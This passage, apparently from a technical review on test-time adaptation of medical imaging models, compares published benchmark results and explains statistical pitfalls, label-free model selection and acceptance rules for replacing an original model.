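A fixed ensemble avoids this build-up of errors because the model never updates. Huang ran the original heart model on 28 resized and flipped copies of each image, reversed the resizing and flipping on the predictions, and averaged them. Mean Dice rose from 0.768 to 0.779, while the best of the five adaptation methods scored 0.742. The gain is small and each image needs 28 runs of the network, but the result for a scan doesn't depend on which patients came before.

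## Test adaptation methods before use and read benchmark gains correctly

To test an adaptation method, researchers take labelled scans from a new site, hide the labels while the method runs, then score its outputs against them. Published gains are usually averages from such tests. One strong method, one easy dataset or a few patients with large improvements can raise an average, so a site needs to look at the separate scores for each method, dataset and patient.

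### Twenty methods on seven kinds of image

Yu and colleagues compared 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image, five from each of the four families described earlier (image, features, outputs and prior knowledge). All started from a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, which the team trained on one public collection and tested on another.

| Target images | Number | Original model, Dice | Methods that beat it | Best method, Dice |
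|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 637 images | 0.481 | 19 of 20 | 0.833 |
| Brain tumour MRI | 60 patients | 0.595 | 18 of 20 | 0.667 |
| Liver CT | 20 patients | 0.660 | 20 of 20 | 0.850 |
| Bowel tissue | 2,208 patches from 16 slides | 0.803 | 6 of 20 | 0.871 |
| Skin lesions | 200 images | 0.853 | 9 of 20 | 0.926 |
| Retinal photographs | 290 images | 0.895 | 16 of 20 | 0.932 |
| Chest X-rays | 138 images | 0.909 | 18 of 20 | 0.966 |

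Of the 140 results, 106 were better than the original model's and 34 were worse. On bowel tissue, 14 methods lowered Dice, and two of the six that raised it did so by only about 0.001.

These counts come from the paper's tables because its text sometimes differs from them. In the text, Yu and colleagues write that 15 methods beat the original model on the retinal photographs, which they label OCT, and 17 on the chest X-rays. They also describe a fall in HD95 from 62.78 to 10.67 on ultrasound as a worsening, although lower values are better.

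The averages for each family look more favourable than the individual scores. Of the 28 averages (four families on seven kinds of image), 23 rose. This is partly due to SFDA-FSM, the method that replaces the amplitudes of an image's broadest waves. It scored highest on five of the seven kinds of image and has a large effect on the average of the family that changes the image.

| Target images | Original model | Family average | Average without SFDA-FSM |
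|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.481 | 0.576 | 0.511 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
| Skin lesions | 0.853 | 0.867 | 0.851 |

Without SFDA-FSM, the family does slightly worse than no adaptation on bowel tissue and skin lesions, and loses about two-thirds of its gain on ultrasound. A hospital that chose another method from the "best" family could easily have chosen one that made results worse.

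SFDA-FSM's results need careful interpretation. On ultrasound it scored 0.833, while the original model had scored 0.722 on held-out images from its own source collection. It also beat the source score on bowel tissue and chest X-rays. This can happen if the target images are easier to outline, but a site should reproduce such a gain before relying on it. For outlining whole brain tumours, including the surrounding swelling, SFDA-FSM's Dice score was 0.676, the lowest of all 20 methods and well below the original model's 0.747.

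The CT result, in which every method helped, rests on 20 patients. Yu and colleagues state that all the improvements were statistically significant. One method, TestFit, raised mean Dice from 0.6595 to 0.6614, a gain of 0.0019. The standard deviation was 0.2833 before adaptation and 0.2155 afterwards. If those figures describe the spread across patients, they limit how consistent the gain can have been, because

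SD(after − before) ≥ |SD(after) − SD(before)| = 0.0678

With 20 patients, the standard error of the mean change is then at least 0.0678/√20 = 0.015, about eight times the gain, so the gain could not be significant in a paired t-test.

The 20 methods may also amount to fewer than 20 separate tests. On ultrasound, two methods from different families have the same mean Dice and standard deviation to four decimal places. Tent and GraTa, a feature-alignment method, differ by only 0.0002 on both CT and bowel tissue.

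### Four methods with one recipe each

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *MedAdaptAgent*. They built a system that tries several adaptation methods at a new site and replaces the original model only if local evidence supports the change. For comparison, they applied four existing methods to every site, each with one fixed recipe. The table gives their Dice scores for ten changes of data, all with U-Nets.

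| Change from source to target | Original model | New statistics | Tent | SAR | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, another hospital | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| Heart MRI, Siemens to GE | 0.773 | 0.549 | 0.746 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| Heart MRI, 1.5 to 3 tesla | 0.842 | 0.822 | 0.835 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Retinal photographs, another hospital | 0.744 | 0.483 | 0.796 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
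| Retinal photographs, full field to close-up | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Retinal photographs, cropped to close-up | 0.383 | 0.520 | 0.707 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 0.723 | 0.539 | 0.324 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Liver, CT to MRI | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| Brain tumour, one MRI sequence to another | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Whole heart, change of contrast | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.111 |
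| Mean | 0.483 | 0.439 | 0.457 | 0.278 | 0.277 |
| Changes on which the method did harm | – | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

All four methods lowered the mean score, and each made results worse on six or seven of the ten changes. SAR and EATA, which were designed to be more stable than Tent, did worst and scored zero on several targets.

The second row is closest to a hospital buying scanners from another manufacturer. It uses M&Ms, a public collection of heart MRI from several vendors. The original model scored 0.773 on the GE scans, and all four methods lowered that score. Tent lowered it least, by a small amount, and EATA most, by 0.276. SAR lowered it by 0.267, but by only 0.009 in Huang's experiment, which also took a heart model from Siemens to GE scans. Huang had already adapted the model to Philips scans, and the two studies may also have used different settings.

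The results in the table are from single runs on two-dimensional images, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. Gu and colleagues set aside 20 target images for adaptation and tested on the rest. They assigned images individually, so slices from one patient could be in both groups. Such overlap would tend to raise the adapted models' scores, so it is unlikely to explain their losses. The team also used the reference outlines to make sure the 20 images contained the organ, which a site without labels could not do.

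The same methods did no better at diagnosis. Across 11 classification tests, replacing the statistics lowered mean AUROC from 0.802 to 0.787, and Tent lowered it to 0.779. Replacing the statistics worsened results in six tests and Tent in seven. The largest loss was 0.154.

### Rebuilding an image does not teach a diagnosis

A method can also train the network on a side task that needs no labels. A masked autoencoder, for example, hides parts of an image and learns to fill them in. In test-time training, the network first learns both this task and the diagnosis, using shared layers. When a new image arrives, the network trains on filling in hidden parts of that image, which updates the shared layers, and then makes its diagnosis. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) reports that this improved results on many benchmarks of everyday images.

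*Investigating Test-Time Adaptation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Stöhr, Götz and colleagues, 2026) found that this success did not carry over directly to medical images. The updates could worsen the diagnosis when the side task's loss was uncorrelated with the main task.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let g_r be the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the shared weights, and g_d the gradient of the diagnostic loss. After one small step of size η along −g_r, the diagnostic loss changes by approximately

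−η (g_d · g_r)

Suppose there are two shared weights, η is 0.1 and g_r is (1, 0). The diagnostic loss falls by 0.06 if g_d is (0.6, 0.8) but rises by 0.06 if g_d is (−0.6, 0.8), even though the reconstruction improves equally in both cases. A site can calculate g_r from the unlabelled image, but it needs the true diagnosis to calculate g_d.

Stöhr and colleagues therefore propose a method, WhiCo, that doesn't change the weights. It shifts and rescales the network's features so that their means, variances and correlations match those of the training data. With source mean μ_s and covariance Σ_s, and target mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t, the standard form of this operation is

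z′ = Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t^(−1/2) (z − μ_t) + μ_s

This extends the earlier renormalisation example from one value to many and has the same weakness. If the new patients have more disease, the correction can remove part of the signal. Stöhr and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points for COVID-19, 3.4 to 10.3 for brain haemorrhage, and up to 21.9 for identifying organs.

Net gains like these do not measure how many correct answers became wrong. A gain of 3.5 points could mean that 3.5 per cent of answers became right and none became wrong, or that 13.5 per cent became right and 10 per cent became wrong.

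### A weak original model is easier to improve

Studies of the same method often disagree because they start from models of different quality. Yu and colleagues' brain tumour model scored only 0.705 on patients from its own source collection, and they acknowledge that a standard U-Net is weak for this task. The model scored 0.595 on 60 African patients, and 18 of the 20 adaptation methods improved that score.

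Without adaptation, Deng and colleagues' model scored 0.784 on 60 African cases, apparently from the same collection, and five of eight existing methods made it worse. The best of Yu and colleagues' 20 adapted models scored only 0.667. The two teams used different source patients and may have prepared the scans differently, but a hospital with the stronger model would have had little reason to adopt a method because it improved the weaker one.

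Gu and colleagues' results, from four methods tested on ten changes, have a similar pattern. On the five changes where the original model's Dice was above 0.7, 19 of the 20 results were worse than the original model's. On the other five, where it was below 0.5, nine results were better, seven were worse and four were unchanged. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a model with a Dice of zero cannot get worse.

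*On Pitfalls of Test-time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality and properties of the original model. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends testing a method on the most robust model available and comparing it with simple alternatives, which can do just as well when properly tuned.

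Adaptation can help one network and harm another with a similar design. Gu and colleagues tested two 3D U-Nets, each with 17 batch normalisation layers. On one, replacing the batch normalisation statistics lowered Dice by 0.373, and Tent lowered it by 0.114. On the other, the same methods raised Dice by 0.084 and 0.215 respectively. Four other networks had no batch normalisation, so both methods left their scores unchanged. A benchmark that counted those results as "not harmed" would make the methods look safer than they are.

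### Researchers may have tuned the method on the answers

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the size of each update and the number of images per batch. If researchers try several settings and report the one with the highest score on the target labels, they have used information that a hospital without labels lacks.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured the effect on everyday photographs. They ran seven methods, most of them with 8 or 16 combinations of settings, and chose among them in different ways. The table gives percentage accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs. The MEMO method adapts to one image at a time and then resets.

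| How the team chose the settings | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on all target labels | 31.37 | 35.98 | 25.01 |
| Highest accuracy on 100 target labels | 30.29 | 32.25 | 23.59 |
| Highest accuracy on source images | 27.98 | 28.87 | 24.17 |
| Best settings from another dataset | 31.08 | 14.60 | 23.93 |
| Lowest entropy on target images | 1.52 | 1.96 | 22.55 |

The original model's accuracy was 17.97 per cent. With settings chosen on the target labels, EATA doubled this and beat Tent. When the settings were carried over from another dataset, EATA's accuracy was lower than the original model's and less than half of Tent's. Choosing settings by entropy gave very poor results for both methods, because a collapsed model has very low entropy. MEMO's accuracy varied little, but it is about ten times slower than the other methods.

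Choosing a method's settings using the target labels did not always make it better than the original model. On another collection, which mixes photographs with other styles of image, six of the seven methods scored below the original model's 54.71 per cent even at their best settings. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that no method they tested could handle all the common kinds of shift, even with settings chosen on the target labels.

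Trying many settings can also produce an apparent gain by chance. Suppose a method has no effect at any setting, and the measured change at each setting is zero plus an independent random error. The best of 8 settings will appear to gain 1.42 standard errors on average, and the best of 16 will appear to gain 1.77. In a test with few patients, the standard error of the change in Dice might be 0.02, so the apparent gains would be 0.028 and 0.035. Errors at different settings are usually correlated, which makes these apparent gains smaller, but a method tried at more settings still has an advantage.

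The risk is practical in medical imaging because the settings matter and sites without labelled scans cannot check them. Yu and colleagues note that performance depends strongly on the size of the updates, the number of steps and how many layers may change. They also note that entropy and consistency are unstable guides when scans come from a different centre.

### Batches in a benchmark differ from a day's scans

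When a method calculates statistics from a batch, the size of the batch affects their accuracy. If a feature varies between images with standard deviation σ, the average of B independent images has a standard error of

σ/√B

The standard error of a batch mean, for independent scans with standard deviation σ, is 0.07σ for a batch of 200 and 0.32σ for a batch of 10. A benchmark with large batches can therefore make a method look steadier than it would be at a small clinic.

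Results can depend on batch size. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024), Tent's error on small corrupted photographs was 27.77 per cent with batches of 200, and 35.89 per cent when the size varied at random between 50 and 200. Other combinations of method and network depend less on the batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that Tent's results with layer normalisation varied considerably for batches of 1 to 16 but much less for batches of 16 to 128. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) scored 43.53 per cent with one image at a time and 43.59 per cent with batches of 64, compared with 41.83 per cent without adaptation.

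The order of the images also matters if the method carries its changes forward. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) gives every method the images in the same order, which makes the comparison fair, but a different order could produce a different ranking. Benchmarks also tend to shuffle their images, while a hospital may scan all its follow-up patients on one day and its emergency cases on another.

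A short test can miss a later collapse in accuracy. Cygert and colleagues tested the adaptation method Tent on one set of images repeated ten times, using settings that had worked well on another dataset. Its accuracy was 28.68 per cent, compared with 60.36 per cent at the best settings for the longer run. On a single pass through the images, the settings chosen on the other dataset had come within one percentage point of the best ones.

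### One score can improve while another gets worse

In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, Tent raised Dice on liver CT from 0.660 to 0.692, but it also raised HD95 from 13.91 to 23.10. The outlines overlapped better with the liver on average, but their worst boundary errors grew, so someone planning radiotherapy might prefer the unadapted model's outlines.

Dice also doesn't distinguish between missing lung and including tissue from outside it. On the chest X-rays, the original model's outlines covered 85.3 per cent of the lung area, and 98.5 per cent of what they enclosed was lung. With Tent, these figures were 96.1 and 91.3 per cent. All 20 methods missed less lung than the original model but included more tissue from outside it, and Dice rose for 18 of them. Whether this change is an improvement depends on what the outlines are for.

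A gain can also be real but too small to make a model usable. Gu and colleagues tested a prostate cancer classifier that had an AUROC of 0.708 at its source hospital and 0.479 on 350 patients elsewhere. Tent raised the lower figure to 0.508, the best result of any method they tried but still about chance.

### The datasets often change several things at once

Most paired collections in these benchmarks differ in more than the scanner. According to Yu and colleagues, their two skin collections differ in cameras, lighting, skin tones and types of lesion. Their liver scans differ in equipment, timing of the contrast agent and extent of disease. A score on such a pair gives little information about which difference a method corrected, as with Deng and colleagues' tumour scans.

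Averaging over different kinds of change can also hide losses. In Gu and colleagues' table, new statistics raised Dice by 0.296 when a liver model went from CT to MRI but lowered it by 0.224 when a heart model went from Siemens to GE. The average of these two results is a gain. A hospital that is only changing its MRI vendor should read the row closest to its own situation, because the gain on CT-trained models doesn't apply to it.

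### How the mean can rise while a third of patients lose

The same thing happens among patients. In the following invented example, a hospital adapts a lesion segmentation model and scores it on nine patients.

| Patient | Lesion | Dice before | Dice after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| B | Large | 0.58 | 0.74 | +0.16 |
| C | Large | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| D | Large | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
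| E | Large | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| F | Large | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
| G | Small | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| H | Small | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| I | Small | 0.79 | 0.57 | −0.22 |

A report could truthfully describe the rise in mean Dice from 0.719 to 0.737 as an improvement, even though the outlines are worse for three of the nine patients, all of whom have small lesions. Mean Dice rises by 0.085 for large lesions and falls by 0.117 for small ones.

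Even the lowest score improves, from 0.50 to 0.57, but the two scores belong to different patients. Patient A scored 0.50 before adaptation, and patient I, whose outline had been one of the best, scored 0.57 after it. Comparing the lowest scores therefore misses the largest loss, which the hospital can find only by comparing each patient's own scores before and after adaptation.

The standard deviation of the nine changes is 0.127, so the standard error of their mean is 0.127/√9 = 0.042. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean change runs from −0.08 to +0.12. The hospital cannot tell from these patients whether adaptation helps on average, but it has a reason to look more closely at small lesions.

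### A test protocol

A site or developer with labelled scans can avoid most of these problems by planning the test before looking at any results.

1. **Choose the comparison.** Test the method against the best original model available, with its preprocessing checked. Include cheaper remedies, such as a new threshold or an average over several altered copies of each scan.

2. **Split the data by patient.** All of a patient's slices and repeat scans belong on the same side of the split. Keep scans without the organ or lesion in the test, since a method can do harm by outlining something that is not there. In the bowel tissue benchmark, Yu and colleagues used the reference outlines to discard patches with almost no gland, which removed many chances for such errors.

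3. **Fix every setting in advance.** This includes the update size, number of steps, batch size, layers, filters and reset rule. A developer could choose them on scans from two vendors and test them once on a third. The report should state how many combinations the developer tried and which labels guided the choice.

4. **Include an unshifted control.** Run the method on held-out patients from the original scanner, where there is nothing to correct. Any loss there is the price of adapting when it isn't needed. If the method carries changes forward, test the original scanner again after the model has adapted to the new one.

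5. **Test several vendors and arrival orders.** Report each vendor separately. Where possible, include people scanned on more than one machine, so that the patients stay the same. Use several random orders and at least one realistic one, with small batches and runs of similar patients, and continue for as long as the model would run between resets. Report the spread of the results as well as their average.

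6. **Calculate each patient's change.** For patient i, this is d_i = (score after) − (score before), with the sign reversed for HD95. Report the mean of the changes, the share below zero, the share below a margin that clinicians consider important, and the largest loss. The margin is needed because a count of harmed cases treats all losses alike. Tent's loss of 0.001 on Gu and colleagues' prostate scans counts as harm just as its loss of 0.399 on abdominal organs does.

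7. **Name the subgroups beforehand.** Lesion size, age, sex, scanner software and previous surgery are reasonable choices, depending on the task. Give the number of patients, the mean change and the share harmed for each. If a developer searches 20 subgroups in which the method has no effect, about one will appear significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

The number of patients sets a limit on what the test can rule out. If a method harms none of 20 patients, the true share it harms could still be as high as

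1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14 per cent

at 95 per cent confidence. To bring this limit down to 1 per cent, the test would need about 300 patients without a single case of harm. The same arithmetic applies within each subgroup, so a test with 300 patients may include only a few dozen with small lesions.

Extra slices or patches from the same patients are a poor substitute. If each of the patients or slides contributes m images, and the changes in images from the same one have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth about

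n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Yu and colleagues' 2,208 patches of bowel tissue came from 16 slides, or 138 per slide. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 78 independent patches. To get a realistic confidence interval, the analyst can resample whole patients or slides with all their images and recalculate the mean change each time.

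## Decide whether to replace the original model when few or no labels exist

A site that has tried several adaptation methods must choose one of the adapted models or keep the original. A validator is a score that ranks the candidates without target labels. The selection gap is the difference in accuracy between the most accurate available model and the one with the best validator score.

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for 13 validators. They trained ten adaptation algorithms on eleven transfers between collections of brain MRI, chest X-rays and retinal images. They saved many snapshots of each network during training, for a total of over 80,000 models. Each model diagnosed one disease (Alzheimer's, pneumonia or glaucoma), and the team scored it by balanced accuracy.

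The algorithms perform unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains on source images as well as target images, so the study does not measure how well test-time adaptation works. The study is still relevant because both approaches produce candidate models that a site must compare without target labels.

In the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, two phases of a large Alzheimer's disease study, the best model reached 93.2 per cent on ADNI-2, while the model selected using the best validator reached 85.7 per cent. The gap averaged 6.4 points over all eleven transfers, even though the team used target labels to find the best validator for each one. When the labels are also used to find the best pairing of algorithm and validator, the average gap, calculated from the paper's full results, is still 3.2 points.

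A hospital without labels must choose one validator in advance. DEV-N was the best single choice on average over the eleven transfers, with a gap of 10.3 points. The table compares the models DEV-N selected with the original model, which is a network trained only on source images, at the snapshot that did best on held-out source images. It also includes two remedies: averaging the predictions of many candidates, and using a few target labels to choose one. SLO and OCT are two ways of imaging the retina. All figures are percentages.

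| Transfer | Original model | DEV-N's choice | Average of many models | Chosen with a few labels | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Brain MRI, ADNI-1 to ADNI-3 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 83.3 | 94.2 |
| Brain MRI, ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 | 77.4 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Brain MRI, ADNI-2 to ADNI-3 | 82.3 | 80.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 92.0 |
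| Brain MRI, ADNI-1 and 2 to AIBL | 88.4 | 82.7 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 93.8 |
| Chest X-ray, RSNA to Child CXR | 74.0 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Chest X-ray, Child CXR to RSNA | 72.4 | 71.9 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Chest X-ray, LDD to CRD | 66.8 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| Chest X-ray, CRD to LDD | 68.6 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Retina, SLO to OCT | 57.9 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Retina, OCT to SLO | 59.5 | 57.9 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
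| Mean | 73.8 | 74.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The best available models averaged 10.7 points above the original, but DEV-N's choices averaged only 0.4 points above it, so selection lost nearly all the potential benefit of adaptation. On five of the eleven transfers, DEV-N's choices were worse than the original.

Part of the gap is probably luck. The team used the same target images to choose the best model and to measure its accuracy. ADNI-2 has 391 people, or about 78 in each of five test groups, so an accuracy of 90 per cent on one group has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The highest of more than 1,000 such scores will usually overstate that model's true accuracy. Luck is a weaker explanation for the largest gap, 10.6 points on the children's chest X-rays, because that collection has 5,856 images. With three other network designs, the gap on the same transfer was 6.1 to 8.3 points.

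### Why low entropy can pick a collapsed model

The entropy validator picks the model with the lowest average entropy, which may be a collapsed model that predicts the same class for every scan. On the transfer from ADNI-1 to ADNI-2, the model it picked scored exactly 50.0 per cent in all five test groups, as a collapsed two-class model does. Over the eleven transfers, the models it picked averaged 54.1 per cent.

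Entropy was somewhat useful for ranking snapshots. Within each algorithm on that transfer, its rank correlation with accuracy was between 0.33 and 0.72. But only the top-ranked model is selected, so a single collapsed snapshot can lead to a bad choice if it ranks first.

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that popular adaptation losses, including entropy, can also serve as validators. This is risky when the model was updated to minimize the same loss. If Tent has lowered a model's entropy over 1,000 steps, low entropy provides little new evidence about whether the diagnoses are correct.

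### Information maximisation assumes balanced classes

The InfoMax validator also requires the predictions to vary between patients:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy and a higher score is better. A collapsed model scores zero, because its average prediction is as one-sided as its individual ones. A two-class model that is certain about every patient and puts half of them in each class gets the highest possible score, 0.69.

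Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have the disease. A model that diagnoses every patient correctly and with certainty scores only 0.33. A model that confidently flags half the patients scores 0.69, although at least 40 per cent of its diagnoses are wrong.

InfoMax can fail even when the classes are balanced, because swapping every diagnosis leaves the score unchanged. In the transfer from SLO to OCT, about 45 per cent of the images showed glaucoma, but the model selected using InfoMax had a balanced accuracy of 45.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

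### Importance weighting needs source images like the new ones

Importance-weighted validation uses labelled source images and gives more weight to those that resemble target images. For n source images, the estimated target error is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ_i, where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

and ℓ_i is the model's error on image i. If older patients are twice as common at the new site, for example, their source scans count double. The weights usually come from a separate classifier trained to distinguish source from target images.

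The method assumes that an image would get the same label at both sites, which annotation shift violates. It also needs enough source images that could plausibly have come from the target. When a new scanner makes almost every image look different, a few source images can receive nearly all the weight. The usual measure of how many images the estimate really depends on is

(Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 99 of 100 source images have a weight of 0.1 and the last has a weight of 90.1. The formula gives 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the model is right about the last image.

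DEV, a later version, reduces this instability by using the fact that the weights should average 1. If they average more than 1 in a sample, and high weights tend to go with high weighted errors, DEV lowers its estimate. DEV-N also normalises the weights. These corrections reduce random error but do not make up for the missing source images.

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, basic importance weighting chose the best model of any validator for adaptation from ADNI-2 to ADNI-3, with a score of 84.8 per cent. When the source was ADNI-1, the model it chose for the same target scored 64.9 per cent. A site doing test-time adaptation often cannot use these validators because it has the trained network but no source images.

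### A score may not be comparable between algorithms

A validator that works for one algorithm can fail for another. On the transfer from OCT to SLO, a validator that gives higher scores to confident and varied predictions had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm's snapshots and −0.42 for another's.

Accuracy on held-out source images was a worse guide to target accuracy when snapshots from different algorithms were pooled. With ADNI-1 as the source and ADNI-2 as the target, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.57 among one algorithm's snapshots, but −0.04 when the ten highest-scoring snapshots from each algorithm were pooled. Hospitals comparing Tent with a pseudo-label method could face the same difficulty, because the two methods change the model's confidence differently.

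### What averaging and a few labels recover

Xiong and colleagues also used every validator to choose a model from each algorithm, then averaged the chosen models' predictions. This ensemble beat the original model on ten of the eleven transfers and had a mean accuracy of 78.0 per cent. On the other transfer, from CRD to LDD, it lost 13.5 points because the average included many poor models. Ensembling also requires a site to train several algorithms and run many networks on each new image.

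Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use a similar average to choose a single model:

1. Within each algorithm, take the model that each validator scores highest.
2. Average the predictions of all these models, and treat the most probable class for each image as a reference label.
3. Score every candidate by how often it agrees with the reference labels, giving each class equal weight.
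4. Use the candidate with the highest agreement.

Over seven transfers, this gave a mean accuracy of 84.5 per cent, compared with 81.5 for the best single validator, and reduced the selection gap from 9.3 to 6.4 points. However, the reference labels come from the candidate models, so if most of them make the same mistake, the method gives a higher score to models that repeat it. The seven transfers did not include CRD to LDD, where averaging had failed.

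For the label budget, the team labelled a few target images and chose the model with the highest accuracy on them. With 25 labelled scans for brain MRI and 5 per cent of the images elsewhere, mean accuracy was 79.5 per cent. The labelled images were also part of the test set, so this figure may be slightly too high.

The model chosen using only five labelled brain scans was worse than the original on all five brain transfers. A model that is 80 per cent accurate has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five scans right, so hundreds of the more than 1,000 candidates could have a perfect score. A site with very few labels should compare one or two candidates with the original instead of searching a large pool.

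### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on the new scans instead of only ranking candidate models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes one that needs several models, labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Two models agree on an image if they give it the same class, so measuring agreement requires no labels.

Across many kinds of shift, models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, and the points lie close to a straight line after a transformation called the probit, Φ⁻¹. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) When this happens, agreement between pairs of models tends to follow the same line. The method uses this as follows:

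1. For each pair of models, measure agreement on source images and on target images.
2. Apply the probit to both, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source images.
4. Estimate its target accuracy as Φ(a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

If a is 0.75, b is −0.2 and a model is 95 per cent accurate on source images, the estimate is Φ(0.75 × 1.64 − 0.2) = 85 per cent.

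A simple case shows when accuracy follows a line. Suppose two classes have means μ and −μ in feature space and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

If the new site multiplies the means by α and the standard deviations by γ, the quantity in brackets scales by α/γ for every classifier, so all the classifiers lie on one line. If the new scanner also changes the direction of μ or the shape of Σ, the factor differs between classifiers, so they no longer lie on one line.

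*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) gives Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, as an example where the accuracy trend does not hold. However, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation can restore it. On Camelyon, Tent raised the fit of the line (R², where 1 is perfect) from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

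Kim and colleagues examined the features of models adapted to noisy photographs to find out why. Before adaptation, the class means for clean and noisy images pointed in clearly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Adaptation with Tent raised this to 0.99, so the means differed by little more than scale. The error in the estimated accuracy fell from 11.99 to 2.34 percentage points. A good fit does not by itself justify an update, because the line can fit well whether adaptation has raised or lowered accuracy.

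To use the method, a hospital needs several different models, not just one vendor's product, and must also run the adaptation on labelled source images. It can check the line for agreement, but it would need target labels to check the line for accuracy. Collapsed models are a particular danger because two models that classify every patient as healthy agree perfectly. Even an error of 2.34 points is large compared with a gain of 4 points, so the estimate may not be precise enough to decide whether to replace the original model.

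### An acceptance rule without labels

MedAdaptAgent, the system by Gu and colleagues, keeps the original model unless a candidate passes a fixed rule. For segmentation without labels, the rule starts with a plausibility score:

q = 0.50 max(0, 1 − H) + 0.35 [1 − min(1, |r − r₀| / (4 max(r₀, 0.05)))] + 0.15 / (1 + max(0, n − 2))

H is the average entropy, r is the share of the image inside the outline, r₀ is the expected share, and n is the number of separate pieces. Confident outlines of about the expected size, in one or two pieces, score highest.

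A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, also compares the original and adapted outlines on up to six images. Let p be the share of comparisons that favour the candidate. The final score is

z = (gain in q) + 0.20 (p − 0.5) − (small penalties for changes in size and number of pieces)

The system accepts a candidate only if q has not fallen and z is at least 0.03. It also rejects outlines that are empty, badly fragmented, smaller than a fifth of the expected share, or larger than four times that share.

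Suppose the expected share is 5 per cent. The original model has an entropy of 0.30 and outlines 4 per cent of the image, while the candidate has an entropy of 0.20 and outlines 5 per cent. Both outlines have two pieces. The gain in q is 0.068, and the size penalty is 0.004. If four of six visual comparisons favour the candidate, z is 0.096 and the system accepts it. If only one does, z is −0.004 and the system keeps the original.

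Gu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on the ten segmentation transfers where fixed adaptation methods had often done harm.

| Rule | Models replaced | Harmful replacements | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | – | 0.483 |
| Lowest entropy | 9 | 5 | 0.460 |
| Plausibility score alone | 8 | 4 | 0.460 |
| Visual comparison alone | 3 | 1 | 0.496 |
| All signals combined | 2 | 0 | 0.502 |

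Combining the signals prevented harm mainly by rejecting most updates. Both accepted updates were for retinal photographs. The rule also rejected new normalisation statistics that would have helped on liver scans. Two successful updates are weak evidence of safety, because the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/2) = 78 per cent, by the calculation used for test size in the previous section.

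For diagnosis, the system uses a simpler rule that checks for collapse and requires a confidence-based score to rise by at least 0.03. This rule harmed 4 of 13 transfers and gave a mean AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.810 for the original models. The segmentation result therefore does not carry over to diagnosis.

### An acceptance rule with 12 to 18 labels

When labels are available, the system compares each candidate with the original on the same cases. For diagnosis, it calculates how much the candidate changes the probability given to the true class:

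g_i = p_candidate(true class of case i) − p_original(true class of case i)

It then resamples the labelled cases 2,000 times and recalculates the mean gain each time. Under the cautious setting, it accepts the candidate only if about 90 per cent or more of the resampled means are above zero. It usually also requires a mean gain of at least 0.005. If there are too few held-out cases for this comparison, the candidate must instead beat the original by 0.05 on the labelled set.

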